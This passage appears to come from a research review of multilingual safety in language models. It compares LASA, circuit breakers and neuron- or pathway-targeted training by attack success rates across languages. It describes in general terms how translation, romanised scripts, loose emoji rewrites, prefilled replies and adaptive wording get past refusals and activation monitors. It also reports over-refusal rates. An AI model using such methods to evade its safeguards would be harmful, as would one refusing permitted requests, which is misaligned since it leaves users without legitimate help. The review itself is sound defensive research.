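Yang and colleagues compared LASA with six methods that train only on text, using the same three languages. They tested every model on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench. The table gives the ASR in percent, as a range for the six text-trained models.

| Model and benchmark | Swahili, original | Swahili, text-trained | Swahili, LASA | Bengali, original | Bengali, text-trained | Bengali, LASA |
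|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56 | 44–57 | 13 | 27 | 11–19 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86 | 56–79 | 25 | 52 | 14–38 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 46 | 19–38 | 8 | 39 | 9–17 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 58 | 23–45 | 16 | 65 | 15–32 | 17 |

The Swahili results are the best evidence for LASA. Text training in English, Chinese and Korean barely helped Qwen on the Swahili MultiJail requests, while LASA cut the ASR to 13% without any Swahili examples. LASA narrowed the gap between languages but didn't close it. With LASA, Qwen's ASR was 0% or 1% in English but still 25% on the Swahili HarmBench requests.

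Averaged over both benchmarks and all ten languages, LASA lowered Llama's ASR from 24.7% to 2.8%. KTO without the detector, the best text-only method on this measure, reached 4.4%. Much of LASA's advantage comes from Swahili, so the case for it rests heavily on one language. Without Swahili, LASA averages 3.4% on HarmBench in Qwen and 2.6% in Llama, while ORPO averages 2.1% and 2.2%. Text training had already made most of the other languages safe, so LASA had little room to improve them.

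GPT-4o judged the replies. When Yang and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements by hand, it was right 96.5% of the time on average but only 80% of the time in Swahili, its least reliable language. These errors are unlikely to explain a fall from around 50% to 13%, unless GPT-4o tended to mistake LASA's replies for safe ones. A few replies in the paper suggest how this could happen. One of LASA's Swahili refusals translates as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before," which is harmless but doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

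Another example request asks for a post persuading people to feed lilies to their cats. The paper labels the request as Swahili, but it is in Italian. The original model and one text-trained model complied in Italian, but LASA refused in Swahili. The mismatch may be a mistake in compiling the examples. If not, LASA sometimes refuses in a language that the user can't read.

### Whether the layer matters

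To test the choice of layer, Yang and colleagues trained the small network on four other layers of Llama, two closer to the input and two closer to the output. The average ASR rose with distance from the bottleneck in either direction. At the final layer it was 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for KTO alone, so adding a detector at the wrong layer can make attacks more likely to succeed. This may be because the model learns to rely on the note and refuses less often when the note is missing.

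This is better evidence for the middle layers than Verma and colleagues' comparison of four layers, because performance got worse on both sides of the chosen layer. But the middle layers may also be the best place to detect harm in English alone. If they work best because languages share representations there, moving the detector to the final layer should increase ASR much more in Swahili than in English.

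Yang and colleagues also measured how the small network's accuracy in Swahili depends on how well the model knows Swahili. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the curve

accuracy at recognising harm = c (1 − a e^(−bm)),

where m is the model's accuracy on Swahili knowledge questions and a, b and c are constants. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, because its slope, abc e^(−bm), shrinks as m grows. The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.988. Fits for Thai and for Qwen3 models were looser, with an average R² of about 0.90.

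The close fit is limited evidence because the curve has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in more than their knowledge of Swahili. Still, the curve's shape is relevant to the competence argument that models are most dangerous in languages they know moderately well. If recognition of harm levels off while knowledge of the language is still improving, a detector at the bottleneck could catch most harmful requests before the model is fluent. The dangerous range would then be narrower for a model with such a detector than for one that relies on its own refusals.

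### Indirect requests and harmless ones

LASA does worse when a request only hints at its meaning. Yang and colleagues tested Llama on harmful requests rewritten with emojis. When the emojis closely matched the original wording, LASA and ORPO both had an ASR of 3%. When the match was loose, LASA's ASR was 11% and ORPO's was 4%. In one example, the model interpreted a string of emojis for buying illegal drugs online as a scenario about risk assessment.

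They suggest that the model has to infer the meaning of such prompts in several steps, and that the bottleneck activations don't yet contain the result. Given ORPO's 4%, the model can refuse most of these requests, so the information must become available somewhere. People also hint at things in ordinary language, through slang, euphemism or a story. A detector that reads one middle layer could miss these hints more often in Swahili than in English, even where it recognises plainly worded requests well.

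Yang and colleagues don't measure over-refusal. LASA preserved or slightly improved average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, which suggests that it rarely interferes with tasks that look nothing like harmful requests. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out requests whose harmfulness depends on how the model answers, and those are the most likely to be refused by mistake. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe often confused harmful and harmless Swahili requests in Qwen2.5-7B when both sounded dangerous. The probe used activations from layer 23, though, while LASA uses layer 19. Testing LASA on Balani and Panda's prompts would show whether it got its low Swahili ASR partly by refusing harmless requests too.

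They also don't test LASA against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker could look for wording that keeps z low while the model still understands the request. The results with loosely matching emojis suggest that such wording exists.

### Circuit breakers

Two years before LASA, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a more drastic use of internal states in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method, representation rerouting, trains a model so that the activations that would support harmful output no longer help produce it. They compare this to a circuit breaker, which cuts the current when something goes wrong.

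They start with two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations whose activations should stay as they are. Let h₀ be the original model's activation for a text and h the activation of the model in training. At step t of T, the loss on a harmful text x and an ordinary text y is

α(1 − t/2T) · max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) + α(t/2T) · ‖h₀(y) − h(y)‖,

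where α is a constant. The first term pushes the harmful activation away from its original direction until the two are perpendicular. The second penalises any change to ordinary activations. At the beginning only the first term counts, and by the end both have the same weight.

For example, if the original harmful activation is (3, 4), moving it to (4, 3) isn't enough, because the cosine similarity is still 0.96. At (4, −3) the similarity is zero, and the loss no longer changes the activation. If the Swahili version of the text produced nearly the same activation as the English one, the training would probably change the Swahili activation too. However, the loss doesn't require this, and Zou and colleagues don't describe using translations in training.

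The circuit breaker loss was applied at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training took only 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one GPU. When a circuit breaker activates, the model tends to produce meaningless text instead of a refusal, so the user gets no harmful help but also no explanation. A developer could detect the change in activations and show a proper message instead.

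Circuit breakers can also respond to the model's reply as the model writes it. This could help in other languages, because a model that misses the harm in a Thai request might still detect it in its answer. Zou and colleagues tested six languages, translating the requests with Google Translate. The table gives the ASR in percent, along with results for R2D2, an adversarially trained Mistral-family model.

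| Language | Mistral, original | R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Guarani | 14.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Average | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |

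Rerouting greatly reduced the attack success rate in every language that the original models knew well enough to give harmful help. The original models had lower attack success rates in Zulu than in Chinese, probably because they knew too little Zulu to give such help, so we can learn little about either defence from the Zulu results.

R2D2 was trained against GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a request. GCG doesn't involve translation, and the training works on the model's output rather than its internal states. Yet R2D2 had a lower average ASR than the rerouted Mistral, and a much lower one in Thai. So we can't simply rank representation-based methods above input-level training for multilingual safety.

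Other differences between the two models complicate this comparison. Zou and colleagues note that R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning before its adversarial training, so the models may have differed from the start. R2D2 also refused 10.6% of 500 harmless English requests from real conversations, compared with 3.4% for the rerouted Mistral and 2.0% for the original, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, the rerouted Mistral had an ASR of 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's reply, the ASR was 4.9% for the rerouted Mistral and 46.9% for R2D2.

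Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and using a small classifier to monitor its activations as it wrote, stopping the reply if any token looked harmful. Across five kinds of attack, the better of two such classifiers left Mistral with an ASR of 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. For Llama-3 the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. Monitoring thus gave most of the benefit of rerouting without changing the model, at least against attackers who didn't know about the classifier. A version of LASA that kept checking the reply might catch some of the Swahili requests it now misses.

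### Training only the components that languages share

Two more recent methods still train on text but restrict which weights can change. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for "safety neurons", where a neuron is a single row or column of an attention matrix. They switch off one neuron at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. In each layer, they take the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on harmful requests, then discard any that are also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. A language's shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons in English.

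Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate from 30% to 67% on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests. Switching off as many random neurons raised it only to 32%. When only the shared safety neurons were switched off, the rate outside English rose from 34% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal in other languages relies on the neurons that English uses. The much smaller effect suggests that refusal in those languages also relies heavily on other neurons, although fewer neurons were switched off in this test.

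Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue for studying connections between neurons rather than single neurons. They start from safety neurons in each layer's MLP and look for connections between neighbouring layers. They count two neurons as connected if the pair tends to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if changing the first has an unusually large effect on the second. These connections make up a language's safety pathways.

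Masking the pathways shared with English had a much larger effect than masking shared neurons. On AdvBench-x, it raised the average ASR outside English from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Strangely, masking all of a language's pathways raised the ASR in Qwen3 only to 83%. Some of the unshared pathways may work against refusal, like the late component that Kompella and Mahajan found in another Qwen3 model.

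Both teams then fine-tuned their models on harmful requests and safe replies translated from English into the target languages. They updated only the weights tied to the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model. The loss is defined only on text, so this is input-level training that uses the model's internals to choose which weights to update.

### How much comes from the translated examples

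Zhang and colleagues tested the data and the choice of neurons separately. The table gives the average ASR on MultiJail in percent.

| Model | Original | English data, safety neurons | Multilingual data, random neurons | Multilingual data, safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |

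The choice of neurons and the multilingual data both matter. In Gemma, training the right neurons on English alone more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR). Miao and colleagues got a different result for Gemma, where English-only training lowered the ASR from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% for multilingual training. In Qwen3, the ASR was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% with multilingual training.

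A calculation by Miao and colleagues shows why English data can help, do nothing or do harm. Let g_E and g_S be the gradients of the loss on English and Swahili examples, counting only the weights that both languages use for safety. If training takes a small step of size η on both, with weight w on the Swahili examples, the Swahili loss changes by about

−η ( g_S·g_E + w‖g_S‖² ).

The first term is the improvement in Swahili from the English examples, and the second is the improvement from the Swahili examples. Suppose g_E has length 3, g_S has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.2. Then the first term is 1.2 and, with w = 1, the second is 4, so the English examples provide less than a quarter of the improvement. If the cosine similarity were −0.2, training on English alone would increase the Swahili loss. This may have happened to Gemma in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

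The calculation also shows that two languages can use exactly the same weights for refusal without training in one helping the other, if their examples pull those weights in different directions. Miao and colleagues compared the difference between harmful and ordinary requests in English with the same difference in other languages, using only the neurons on shared pathways. The two differences were positively aligned in every language they tested. Alignment was generally stronger in languages with more training text and weaker in languages such as Nepali, which may therefore depend more on examples of their own.

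Refusal training can also protect languages that are missing from the training examples. Both teams left out one language at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama model's ASR in Bengali was above 65% on both AdvBench-x and MultiJail. It fell to 12.8% and 15.2% when training left out Bengali, and to 0.6% and 6.0% when training included it, so most of the protection came from other languages. Miao and colleagues left out five languages in turn, and Gemma's average ASR on MultiJail in those languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. This agrees with the RefusEU result, where training on eleven other languages made a model refuse in English.

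### Whether targeting the shared parts is worth it

The strongest evidence that restricting the weights helps comes from tests on Qwen3. Miao and colleagues compared their method with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
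| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 8.3 |

Measured by average attack success rate on MultiJail, LoRA did as well as the pathway method in Gemma and nearly as well in Llama, even though it doesn't take into account where safety is located. Targeting safety pathways made a large difference only in Qwen3. On AdvBench-x, LoRA did slightly better than the pathway method in Llama.

Miao and colleagues also tested the shared-neuron method. On MultiJail, attacks on Llama succeeded 5.3% of the time with that method and 4.6% with their own. The difference is about two requests per language, which is too small to show whether targeting neurons or pathways works better.

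Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures also need checking. Their LoRA results for Gemma and Llama are identical to two decimal places on both benchmarks, which is probably a copying error. Their LoRA baseline for Gemma has an ASR of 33% on MultiJail, far higher than the 2.5% that Miao and colleagues report. The advantage of targeting neurons is therefore hard to judge from their paper alone.

Over-refusal is a particular concern here because the safety examples pair harmful requests with safe replies, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing more requests of every kind. Zhang and colleagues give only a few examples of harmless requests that their model still answers, such as one for a "chocolate bomb" dessert. Miao and colleagues found that refusals on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, the model in which targeting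 safety pathways mattered most. They don't break these rates down by language, so it is unclear whether the increase was larger in Swahili or Bengali.

LASA looks good compared with these methods, considering that it used no Swahili or Bengali examples. In Llama, its ASR on MultiJail was 8% in Swahili and 5% in Bengali. The pathway and neuron methods both trained on the target languages. The pathway method reached 5.7% in Swahili and 10.8% in Bengali, and the neuron method reached 8.7% and 10.0%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different setups, and the original model's Swahili ASR was 46% in one and 38% in the other.

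A fair comparison would train models with all three methods on the same examples in English, Chinese and Korean, then test them on Swahili requests that sound dangerous, some harmful and some harmless. If the LASA model refused many more of the harmful requests than the other two and no more of the harmless ones, detecting harm at the bottleneck would be a substitute for examples in the target language. That would matter most for languages such as Guarani, where developers have the least text to train on and the fewest people to check a translation.

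## Where shared representations and human judgement part

If all three links of the chain held, the model would treat requests alike when they lay close together in its shared layers. This would help only if those are the requests a bilingual reader would call the same.

A model may represent two requests differently even though people consider them the same, as Llama's layers largely do with a request and its cipher-encoded version. It may also give similar representations to requests that people consider different, such as a question about a local custom and an insult to the people who follow it.

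### One request in nine versions

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether models treat a request the same way when its parts are in different languages. They divided each harmful request into what the user asks the assistant to do, such as "write a script", and the harmful operation, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions. The words connecting the two parts stayed in English. Some versions look odd, but someone who knows all three languages would normally read all nine as the same request.

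The team started with 300 harmful requests and kept 190. They dropped a request if language models divided it in different places, or if another model didn't classify every translated version as keeping the original intent. No bilingual reader checked the translations. In October 2026 they sent each version once to four models, and two other language models classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of replies that the second classifier labelled as refusals, and its labels closely matched those of the first.

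| Request in | Operation in | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 96.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 88.9 |
| Spanish | English | 95.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 88.4 |
| English | Spanish | 89.4 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 88.4 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 77.9 |
| Chinese | English | 93.2 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 81.6 |
| English | Chinese | 88.2 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 79.5 |
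| Chinese | Chinese | 87.3 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 75.8 |
| Spanish | Chinese | 85.7 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 79.5 |
| Chinese | Spanish | 88.8 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 74.7 |

Mistral shows the clearest pattern. Its refusal rate was 11 points lower when both the request and the harmful operation were in Spanish than when both were in English. Translating only the harmful operation produced the whole drop, while translating only the request made almost no difference. A test that translates the whole sentence would detect the gap between English and Spanish but couldn't identify which part caused it. It would also leave out the mixed sentences that many bilingual people write.

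The evidence for this pattern is weaker in the other models. Under the first judge, Mistral refused 13.7 points more often when only the request was in Spanish than when only the operation was (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 18.9). The difference was 5.3 points for Gemini in both languages and for DeepSeek in Spanish, but these results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek, so its result needs repeating on new requests. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything in every version, which suggests that a model can behave almost identically across these three widely used languages, at least on harmful requests.

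The harmful operation may matter more because it carries the harm, or because it is longer. In Chinese it averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 6.1 for the request. Comparing requests with a long first part and a short operation would help separate these explanations. Misunderstanding is a less likely cause. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to identify both parts of each prompt and kept only the requests it understood in both versions. For those requests, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese.

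The study doesn't show how these rates compare with those for fluent translations of the whole sentence. Even the versions with both parts in Spanish still have English connecting words, and the team left its whole-sentence translations out of the comparisons. The study also tested only 50 harmless requests, too few to show whether the effect is specific to harm.

Models can also treat equivalent requests differently when only the script changes. Ifebi and colleagues found that models complied far more often with Hindi and Korean requests written in Latin letters than with the same requests in their usual scripts. Many Hindi speakers type this way on their phones. Some of the responses counted as compliance may again be useless text.

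### Commands and politeness

An informal analysis on a discussion forum suggests that a refusal direction may track how someone phrases a request more than what they ask for. Its author estimated a direction in nine small models from pairs of opening phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", then tested it on 20 sets of four English sentences. A set might contain a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a statement about each object. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its score about eight times as much as whether its content was harmful.

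This evidence is tentative because it comes from only twenty sets, the method differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, and the author reports no test of whether the direction controls refusal in these models. Standard refusal directions also come from harmful and harmless requests that are both mostly commands, so subtracting one average from the other should remove much of what commands have in common. But the author found the same pattern with a second direction estimated only from pairs of commands. Commands and statements may differ so much in activation space that even a slight accidental overlap between the direction and that difference outweighs the effect of content.

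If real refusal mechanisms behave this way, grammar could produce an invariance gap even where the model detects harm equally well across languages. English usually marks a command with a bare verb, "write". Hindi has "likh", "likho" and "likhie", in increasing order of respect. Spanish distinguishes the familiar "escribe" from the formal "escriba", and a Swahili speaker can soften "andika" to "uandike". A Japanese speaker may avoid the command and ask whether the other person would do them the favour of writing. A bilingual reader notices the differences in courtesy but recognises the same request.

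Suppose that a model computes

refusal score = 2 × harm + 3 × resemblance to an English command,

and refuses at a score of 4. A harmful English command with a value of 1 on both scores 5, and a harmless one scores 3, so the model handles both correctly. If a polite form in another language has a resemblance of only 0.5, a harmful request scores 3.5 and the model answers it. If some other form has a resemblance of 1.4, even a harmless request scores 4.2 and the model refuses it. The model reads harm perfectly in all three languages.

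Translated benchmarks could easily hide such an effect. For example, Google Translate set the level of politeness in each language for the PolyRefuse prompts of Wang and colleagues. To test for the effect, researchers could have native speakers write each request at several levels of politeness, then compare refusal within each language before comparing it with English.

More forceful wording can reduce refusal even when the task stays the same. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge how offensive a text was, using prompts that varied in how strictly they required an answer. When the prompt didn't require one, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 55% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Models tended to refuse less as the prompt became stricter. However, these instructions concern the form of the answer rather than the grammar of a command.

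### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that represents harmless requests too much like harmful ones will refuse some of the harmless ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* plots final-layer activations, and the harmless requests that models tend to refuse often fall near the boundary between plainly harmless requests and harmful ones. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and don't show the middle layers, where languages share representations, so they only suggest what happens in those layers.

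The same work measured how often models refused its harmless requests that look toxic. Llama-2-7B refused 61% of them in English, 16% in Japanese, 8% in French, 6% in Chinese and 1% in Italian. The paper suggests that models become more cautious in languages where their safety mechanisms are less robust, but the high English figure is evidence against this. The requests in different languages were not translations of one another, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves. If the gap is real, a defence that made this model's Italian refusals match its English ones would also make it refuse more harmless requests in Italian.

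Over-refusal is much rarer when newer models are asked ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Requests that quote harmful language are harder to judge. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Models wrongly refused far more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and text length didn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that informal style and idioms in the Spanish texts may have caused the extra refusals. A word can sound hostile in one country and friendly in another, so a model that treats it as hostile everywhere misses a distinction that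 Spanish speakers make.

### The same words in another setting

Idiom and law can change the meaning or legal implications of a literal translation. In Spain, "coger el autobús" means to catch the bus, but in Mexico and Argentina "coger" is a vulgar word for sex. Asking where to buy pepper spray is ordinary in most of the United States, but in Britain private citizens cannot legally possess it. Both countries use English, so the language of a request is a poor guide to which rules apply.

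We can add the setting to the definition of language-invariant refusal. If c is what the model knows about the user's location and purpose, the requirement becomes

P(refuse | x, c) = P(refuse | T(x), c).

A model may then answer differently in London and Texas, as long as its answer for each place stays the same when the request is in Spanish. Requests whose wording implies a different setting in each language are harder, because translating x also changes c.

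Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, compared faithful translations with versions adapted to African settings. They used 100 harmful requests and human translators, and covered English and seven African languages. The table gives the ASR in percent for three of the models.

| Model | English, original | English, adapted | Swahili, translated | Swahili, adapted | Yoruba, translated | Yoruba, adapted |
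|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Adapting the requests also raised the attack success rate in English, so much of the effect does not depend on language. A test of language invariance would find hardly any gap between GPT-4o's rates on adapted requests in English and Swahili, even though the model complies with almost a quarter of those requests in both languages.

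However, some adapted requests may deserve a different answer. One original request is for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version is a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in two national exams in Uganda, which a journalist or a worried parent might also ask. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted requests are not directly equivalent to the originals. The localised requests of Oppong and colleagues had the same problem. The higher ASR therefore reflects both a failure to recognise harm in a local setting and a change in what the user asks for.

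### Harm that depends on local norms

Some content is harmful or offensive mainly because of where it appears. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives the examples of recommending chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death, and suggesting red ink for name tags in South Korea. Neither would normally justify a refusal, but a helpful assistant should know about both sensitivities. The benchmark tests sensitivities like these separately from malicious requests that exploit local platforms and conditions.

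*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) measured how well guard models handle local norms in seven Southeast Asian countries. Every local-language prompt also has an English version, so the team can separate the effect of language from that of culture. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the detector more reliably ranks harmful prompts above others.

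On general harmful and harmless prompts, the detectors' average score was 5.7 points lower in the local languages than in English. On prompts that require knowledge of local norms and taboos, it was about 36 points lower than on general prompts, and the drop was almost the same in English and in the local languages. Making the detectors perfectly invariant to language would therefore remove almost none of that drop.

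Part of the 36-point drop may come from the measure, because a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of harmful prompts in the test. That percentage may be lower in the culturally specific set, which has more ambiguous prompts, because Tasawong and colleagues counted ambiguous prompts as safe. When they tested responses instead and counted ambiguous ones as harmful, the drop was about 21 points, which is still several times the effect of language.

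People disagreed about these cases too. Four annotators labelled each example, and the team marked those without a clear majority as "sensitive". Annotators were split, for example, on whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticising it is not illegal, so the law doesn't settle whether an assistant should answer. The team examined the confidence of three guard models and found that they still tended to label sensitive examples confidently as safe or harmful.

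### The shared level as a proxy for human judgement

The strongest argument for relying on the shared layers is that nobody has to define by hand which requests are equivalent. The model learned to represent translations similarly because this helped it predict text written by people who use those languages. Developers can use these layers to compare any two requests the model can interpret, including ones no rater has seen. They could never collect human judgements for every request in every language.

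Cultures disagree least about the requests that matter most. People almost everywhere would object to instructions for poisoning a neighbour. Local references don't confuse good detectors when the intent is clear. GPT-4o scored 98.9 in English and 98.1 in the Southeast Asian languages on prompts about local topics, which native speakers wrote to be plainly safe or unsafe. A proxy that captures the purpose of the request may be good enough for this kind of harm, and examples can correct its remaining errors.

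The opposing argument is that the shared layers inherit the categories of mostly English training text. The logit lens and topic-steering results suggest this. The datasets used to find harm directions are also largely English. A distinction that matters in Thai but seldom appears in English text may be only weakly represented in the shared space, and the model could then miss it in both languages. The invariance gap would be zero, so a developer who looked only at the gap would not find the mistake.

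An experiment by Tasawong and colleagues gives this argument some support. They instructed three models to consider the norms of the country concerned. On culturally specific prompts in local languages, the instruction raised SEA-LION's score by 7.3 points but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. SEA-LION's training included extensive Southeast Asian text, so the instruction seems to help only if a model has already learned the norms. But the three models also differ in other ways. Giving the same instruction to Gemma 3 27B, the model on which SEA-LION builds, would better test the effect of the regional training.

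Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat universal norms as local. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 975 norms that they consider universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 specific to one of 49 countries. They asked 21 models whether each norm was universal or local. No model called more than 8% of the local norms universal, but GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms local.

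The models' answers depended heavily on the question. When the team asked, one country at a time, whether each norm was specifically tied to that country, models linked up to 33% of the local norms to another country. Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct, since neighbouring countries share many customs.

Recognising whose norm applies didn't guarantee a good reply either. Six models classified over 97% of the norms correctly, but when Liang and colleagues showed them mistaken statements about norms, they accepted or worsened 40% to 42% of them. A model may not use a cultural distinction even if its shared layers represent it, just as it can recognise harm and still fail to refuse.

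Training can teach a model local categories of harm. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) distinguishes general harm from cultural harm, which misrepresents or demeans a particular community. Preference training with culturally informed feedback cut Mistral 7B's rate of harmful outputs from 72% to 3%. Such training needs judgements from people who know the culture, so it loses the proxy's main advantage of not needing anyone to supply them.

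The argument for basing refusal on shared representations is much stronger for plainly harmful requests than for requests whose harm depends on local norms. It is also weaker when attackers are determined, because adaptive attacks have defeated defences that read activations. Even without an adaptive attack, loosely matching emoji prompts weakened LASA.

### An evaluation with bilingual raters

To find out how well closeness in the shared layers matches human judgement, researchers need judgements that don't come from a model. They could proceed as follows:

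1. Native speakers write pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, with similar length and structure. They write half of the pairs first in English and half first in the other language, and include polite, informal and local phrasing. Translators then put each request into the other language.
2. At least three bilingual raters, who have seen no model output, decide whether each translation asks for the same thing as the original. They then decide separately whether an assistant should answer it in a stated country. The researchers keep split votes as a category of their own.
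3. The model summarises each request in English, and people check whether it has understood.
4. Native speakers label each reply as a refusal, an answer or neither.
5. For the translations that raters call equivalent, the researchers compare refusal between languages, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

The check on understanding is essential in low-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly summarised the harmful goal of 99% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% in the four lower-resource languages. Even in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% of the harmless replies that the study audited from these models were real refusals. Researchers should report results with and without the requests a model misunderstood, because removing them may leave an easier set of requests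 in one language than in another.

Human labels also matter for the replies. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label replies in each of six African languages and compared the majority label with GPT-4.1's. The two agreed 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. An error rate that varies so much between languages could create a false gap in refusal rates or hide a real one.

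The researchers would also record activations in the shared layers and compute an AUC, the probability that a random pair of equivalent requests lies closer together than a random pair that raters call different. The different pairs should include rejected translations and pairs that match a harmful request with the translation of its harmless partner, because unrelated sentences would make the test too easy. The researchers should compare distance along the harm direction separately, because refusal may depend on that alone.

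If the AUC is high regardless of the language in which the requests were first written, the shared layers are a good proxy for human judgements of equivalence. If it is high for requests first written in English but close to 0.5 for those first written in Yoruba, the layers probably reflect English distinctions. This comparison is fair only if the model understands both groups of requests equally well and raters agree about both equally often.

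A study of this kind needn't be very large. If a model gives different answers to a fraction d of n equivalent pairs and the true gap is close to zero, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). With 400 pairs and different answers on 10% of them, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points on either side. With 190 pairs, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it would extend about 4.5 points.

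When raters agree that two requests are equivalent but disagree on whether an assistant should answer them, the study can't count either answering or refusing as an error. It can still check whether the model makes the same choice in both languages when the stated country is the same.
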